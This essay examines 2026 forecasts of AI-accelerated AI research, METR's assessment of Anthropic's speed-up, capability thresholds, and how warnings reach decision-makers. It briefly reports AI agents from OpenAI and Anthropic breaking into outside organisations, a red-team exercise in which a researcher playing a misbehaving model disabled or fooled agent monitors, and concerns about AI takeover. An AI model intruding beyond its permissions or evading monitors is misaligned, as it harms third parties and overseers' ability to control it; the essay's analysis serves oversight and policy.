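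Naam says the scenario still looks much too fast on a different measure, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete inside OpenAI. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no such data when they wrote it, and he says many of their predictions have been stunningly accurate. AI progress can be behind the scenario on one measure and ahead of it on another, so a single verdict on whether *AI 2027* is "on track" isn't very informative.

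### Who was surprised in November 2026?

METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before but would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues check their forecasts against this figure. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

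According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and that, because of the report, he thinks superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris sees about a one-in-three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year.

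People at METR were surprised even though the organisation had considered the possibility. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the chance of a substantial acceleration in AI research. METR was right to raise this possibility, even though its team thought it unlikely.

The miss looks even larger when measured by researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive researchers must become to double the rate of AI progress. Growing training compute also contributes to progress, so doubling the total rate requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. That improvement depends on both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of algorithmic improvement grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must become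 four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner.

In the spring, Greenblatt had estimated the productivity gain at about 1.6 times. Cotra's figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for themselves in polls, but METR treats those polls as very weak evidence, and Cotra stresses that her own estimate is very uncertain. Her estimate would fall sharply if other causes had contributed more to the acceleration.

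The forecasters are all being judged against an estimated outcome. Toby Ord interprets the test scores as showing that Anthropic's progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of that smaller gain, it multiplies the pace by about 1.3, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected. Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, not on the scores. That is a fair reply, but outsiders still can't tell exactly how wrong Greenblatt was.

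### Who expected it?

Anthropic's staff were the least surprised. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish wrote that the company began arranging the assessment earlier in the year "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate". In its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, about six weeks before METR published, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

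Mowshowitz says he was not surprised either, because he had already taken such statements seriously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asks why people needed METR's confirmation before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own progress. He has a point, since the companies had much better information than anyone outside them. But they also benefit from seeming to improve quickly, and outsiders had good reason to discount their staff's estimates after earlier trials showed developers misjudging how much AI helped them. Anyone who dismissed all the companies' claims would have missed this acceleration, though believing them all would probably have meant expecting several others that never happened.

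It is also hard to compare Mowshowitz's foresight with that of people who gave numbers without a record of what he predicted. Greenblatt's range and Kokotajlo's 4% look worse than a general expectation of acceleration, but they are more useful because their error can be measured. Mowshowitz now thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report.

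### Why forecasts fail when the slope changes

Extrapolating a trend works well while the trend lasts, and it usually beats guessing. But it can't predict when the trend will change, and there are very few past changes to learn from. Trends have clearly steepened twice since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, once across the industry in 2024 and once at Anthropic in late 2025. If such changes happen at random at a constant rate, two in about three and a half years are compatible with a yearly chance of anywhere from 7% to 87%.

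Some forecasters predict changes in a trend's slope, as *METR Time Horizons* does with its argument about reinforcement learning's share of compute. This is better than extending the line because it gives a reason for the change. But if METR can't measure the longest horizons, it will be hard to tell whether the prediction was right.

Outsiders were also extrapolating from incomplete data. They couldn't see Anthropic's unreleased models, which would have been the most informative data points, so better statistics would not have helped much.

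Even an ideal forecaster will sometimes be surprised. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of remaining rolls is 20. Someone who predicts "about 20 more" each time makes no mistake but will still be far off at the end. When a system leaves a stable state by chance, the expected wait likewise stays the same until it leaves.

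This excuse works for one surprise but not for many in the same direction. If forecasters use all the available information, their next revision should be about as likely to predict slower progress as faster. On mathematics benchmarks, they repeatedly revised towards faster progress, so bolder forecasts would probably have been more accurate. The record on dates for AGI is more mixed, since the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later and then earlier. Someone who always assumed that experts were too cautious would have been right in November 2026 but wrong about radiologists.

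### A wrong date or a wrong kind of change?

If AI significantly speeds up AI research in 2026, a forecaster who expected this in 2028 got the date wrong, but one who thought a shortage of compute would prevent it misunderstood how AI research works. The second error matters more, because it also affects what the forecaster should expect next.

Lifland and colleagues mostly made the first kind of error. Their model already included AI speeding up its own development, but this happened sooner than they expected. They are still trying to work out which of their assumptions was wrong. Christiano has also moved towards much earlier dates. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and is calling for a pause. He hasn't necessarily switched to Yudkowsky's view, because he always expected very rapid progress after several years of increasingly useful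 AI.

Tom Davidson separates the two questions explicitly. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says the report strongly changed his view of how soon AI will automate AI research, but only moderately raised his estimate of how likely this is to cause an intelligence explosion. He divides the feedback loop into three links:

- Better AI provides more research labour. This link now looks much stronger to him, because a moderate rise in ability brought a large rise in useful labour.
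- More labour increases the total research effort. Here he changed his mind only slightly. A doubling of speed counts against the view that a lack of compute for experiments would stop progress almost immediately, but compute could still become a bottleneck later.
- More research effort produces better AI. Some of the recent gains may have come from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier to achieve. This suggests that a given amount of research buys somewhat more than he had thought.

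Davidson adds that people who doubt AI caused most of the acceleration should be less impressed by the gain in labour. But they still have to explain the faster progress, so they should be more willing to conclude that research effort was more productive than expected.

The new forecasts for 2027 also don't all assume an explosion. One of Lifland and colleagues' methods extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, and still gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028, and extrapolating the share of work that the company hands to AI gives late 2027. This rough agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the methods all depend on recent data from Anthropic, and a temporary spurt there would make all the predicted dates too early.

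Their full model, which allows for further acceleration, is very sensitive to small changes in its inputs. When they kept only the simulated histories in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold by November, the median date was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted dates moved later, because a speed-up that had already begun by May must have been growing more slowly.

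## Would anyone be warned in time?

A forecast of faster progress helps only if someone acts on it. That requires a sign of the change, someone to measure it, and a person with the power to respond who receives the result and believes it. The largest AI companies have tried to arrange this in advance with *capability thresholds*. A company names a level of ability it considers dangerous, describes the protections it plans to have in place by then, and tests its models to see how close they are. This kind of warning doesn't need a stable state, as rising variance in a lake does, because the company measures the ability directly.

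### How early should the alarm sound?

If the ability doubles every four months and the company tests for it every six, it grows about 2.8-fold (2 to the power 6/4) between tests. If the doubling time falls to two months, it grows eightfold. A model could be well below the threshold at one test and its successor far above it at the next, even if progress was smooth.

Companies can test more often and set the alarm below the level they are worried about. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months. In its 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning, with a safety margin to cover the time between tests. Both companies have since revised these documents,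 but the reasoning still applies.

The margin also has to cover the time it takes to respond. If tests are *T* months apart, new protections take *R* months to install and the ability doubles every *D* months, then in the worst case it grows by a factor of

2^((*T* + *R*)/*D*)

between passing the alarm level and the protections being ready. The table gives this factor when protections take three months.

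| Time between tests | Margin if ability doubles every 4 months | Margin if ability doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.8 | 23 |
| 3 months | 2.8 | 8 |
| 1 month | 2 | 4 |

Monthly testing helps a lot, but even daily tests would require a margin of about 2.8 at the faster rate, because the protections would still take three months.

A wide margin is hard to use. Suppose a company tests its models every six months and wants its protections ready before the models reach a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. At the slower rate, the alarm would need to be set at about 34 hours, but METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. At the faster rate, it would need to be set at about 7 hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed in February by METR's central estimate.

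When a model passes nearly everything in a test, the test can no longer show that the model is below a threshold. The LessWrong post *wunan's shortform* quotes a critic who complained that all the tests of AI research ability in one developer's model documentation were close to this point. This second-hand quotation is weak evidence about any particular model, but the complaint is sound. Near-perfect scores give little reason to rule out a rapid acceleration.

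Tying tests to effective compute makes them more frequent when progress speeds up. But a company has to estimate effective compute, while it can measure raw compute by counting chips and hours. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so a schedule based on raw compute alone would not have brought the tests forward.

### Two years of progress in one

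Rodriguez summarises Anthropic's threshold for AI research as the point where its AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its AI much harder to steal, even for the world's best-resourced hackers, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

Because this threshold is a rate, an analyst needs results from several models over many months to check it, so the estimate partly describes the past. If the pace rose steadily from 1.5 to 2.5 times the old rate over a year, the average for that year would be 2. An analyst who used the yearly average would report the crossing six months after it happened.

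Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on private evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. In its original review, METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. It found that the survey was weak, that Anthropic had neglected the possibility of a speed-up before full automation, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

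METR added that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of what people had learned since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6 but a poor basis for a warning system, because if the model had been dangerous, this kind of evidence would have shown it only after the public had the model.

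In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the unpublished version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. It still wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

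METR was right to object. Suppose an estimate of 1.97 has a typical error of 0.3 in either direction. There is then about a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2, so answering only "no" omits a nearly even chance that the answer is yes. A company that wanted to act whenever the chance exceeded 10% would have to act at about 1.6. Anthropic's belief that its own estimate was probably too high would lower the 46% somewhat, but it can't justify reporting only whether the estimate was above or below 2.

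METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the company's "early warning threshold". An early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, so the two judgements are compatible, and the low risk in July was no reason to delay the warning.

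Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already, based on her reading of METR's assessment and the company's policy. Whether it has depends on what has to double. METR estimated that Anthropic's overall pace had roughly doubled by October, but its figures imply that AI alone multiplied the pace by only about 1.7. So Anthropic would be at the threshold if the overall pace counts, but short of it if only AI's contribution does. A company can't know when to act on a threshold if its staff and reviewers could reasonably disagree about which number to compare with it.

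Anthropic reportedly answered the question in documents for its stock-market launch. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, and again on 10 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Rodriguez reports that in the latest version Anthropic says it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. She adds that the company says it is evaluating the implications but has not said what it will do.

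This is a paraphrase of a legal document, and the exact wording matters because a company that has measured a doubling should already have its protections in place, while one that expects a doubling from its next model may still have a few months to put them in place. If Rodriguez's account is accurate, Anthropic's public answer changed from "not yet" to "yes" in about three months.

### What happens after the alarm?

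A threshold is more useful if crossing it commits the company to something. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin. Among them are that the current version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable, and that a separate compliance framework has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. The lack of rules on internal use is a serious gap for AI research, since an unreleased model can speed up the development of its successor.

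Anthropic's incentives also conflict. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the company's core business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. On that interpretation, the event that should trigger a warning is also a commercial goal. ETV Bharat reproduces a promise by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish of a report within weeks on where the company stands against its policy and on new safety measures. That report would be a response, but the threshold may have passed by then.

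It is harder for one company to slow down than to improve its security. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Dario Amodei's call for a global voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Amodei could therefore receive a warning and believe it, yet be unwilling to slow down alone.

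### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cyber capability on 5 February 2026, as a precaution. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached "Critical", the next level up, Reuters reported. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and began a limited release two days later.

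The two ratings were about seven months apart. A company that tested every six months would have had one scheduled test between them. In that time, a quantity that doubles every four months would have grown about 3.4-fold. Work on any protections that take more than seven months to build would have had to begin before the first High rating.

OpenAI handled the uncertainty better here than Anthropic did in its public statement that month. Without waiting to establish that Astra was Critical, it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, which gave it 25 days of extra protection before the rating was final. When the evidence is uncertain, a company that acts unless it can rule out a crossing will respond earlier than one that waits until a crossing is established. However, OpenAI's own agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July, so the pause came before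 the final rating but after the first serious incident.

### Companies that found out late

Testing a model's abilities does not replace detecting what it has done. The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. That was nine days after the intrusion began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly.

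Anthropic's delay may have been much longer. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July the company disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some of which dated back to April. In both cases the developer ran the systems that caused the harm, so it was in the best position to notice, but that evidently isn't enough if nobody recognises the evidence.

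Nine days would be a quick response to a trend that doubles every four months, but it is far too slow for an intrusion that lasts three days. Periodic tests can warn a company that its models have become capable of such an attack, but only continuous monitoring could reveal an attack in time to stop it.

### What the public learns, and when

People outside a company have to wait even longer. One of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in July, but METR's verdict on the models the company had in the middle of that month did not appear until 5 November, 16 weeks later. Anthropic had trained newer models by then, so even a careful outside review was out of date when it came out.

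The acceleration is clear only when analysts include unreleased models, so an official who watched only public releases could reasonably have concluded in October that there had been one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes McCandlish, the responsible scaling officer who oversees Anthropic's threshold policy, as acknowledging that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the laboratories.

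Outsiders also have to decide whether to believe a company that stands to gain. Anthropic would be worth about $1.02 trillion at the top of the price range in its November filing, according to Observer, so a sceptic could dismiss the reported crossing as advertising. A stock-market filing is harder to dismiss than a blog post, though, because a company can face legal claims over false statements in it. The National Law Review notes that the regulator's staff may also ask companies to substantiate business claims. The public may therefore have got a more candid answer from a document written for investors than from the August risk report, which was written to provide one.

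### Better warnings and their costs

Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies would address several of these problems at once and would take little labour. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

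People with access to an AI company can learn things that its documents don't show. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost at once, so current models, which reason in readable text, would find it much harder to do the same.

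The terms on which outside reviewers get access matter as much as the access itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of Anthropic's August report, was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto still weakens the whole system, because readers who see no unfavorable review can't tell whether none exists or the company blocked one. For the November assessment, METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, so readers could learn the verdict even though they couldn't check most of the reasoning.

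Secrecy has benefits here, since a warning that showed rivals how to go faster would speed up the change it warned about. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then examine the evidence without giving it to every competitor, provided it didn't leak. But Anthropic faces this proposal partly because it gave METR access. If the most open company is the first to receive a subpoena, others may decide to keep evaluators out, unless the law requires the same access from every company.

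Regular assessments of whole companies would also cover models that are never released to the public. In early 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it considers this approach much more promising than assessing one model at its release. METR carries out such assessments, so it has an interest in the idea, but the three unreleased Anthropic models support its case, since a system that looked only at releases would have missed them all.

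Companies could disclose some less sensitive facts without outside help. If a rule had given them 30 days to publish the benchmark scores of any internal model that beat their best public one, outsiders would have learned of Anthropic's July model by the end of August instead of in November. The drawback is that rivals would learn from a high score that an advance is possible, and may spend more as a result. But they would learn much less from a score than from a description of the method, so McCandlish's objection to publishing the causes of the speed-up applies only weakly to scores.

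Tracking how much research AI does could provide an earlier sign, since AI has to take over research before that research can improve its successors. METR recommended that Anthropic improve its staff surveys and report other evidence that might change before AI progress does. Current measures are easy to misread because Anthropic uses its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads. Public records avoid this problem. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for signs that discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms were accelerating. Anyone can repeat such an analysis without a company's permission, but a discovery enters the record only after a model capable of it exists.

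More indicators also mean more false alarms. Suppose a dangerous acceleration begins in 5% of quarters, and an indicator detects 90% of these accelerations but also goes off in 10% of ordinary quarters. About a third of its alarms are real. If the company waits for two such indicators to go off together, and their errors are independent, about 81% of alarms are real, but the company misses 19% of the accelerations instead of 10%.

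How much evidence an alarm should need depends on what it triggers. More frequent tests and better security are useful even after a false alarm, so one indicator should be enough to justify them. Pausing a training run costs far more, and a company that has paused twice for nothing may ignore the third alarm, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence, such as agreement between several indicators. Agreement helps less when the indicators share a source. For example, staff surveys and automation ratings from one company can both rise because people there have become more enthusiastic about AI.
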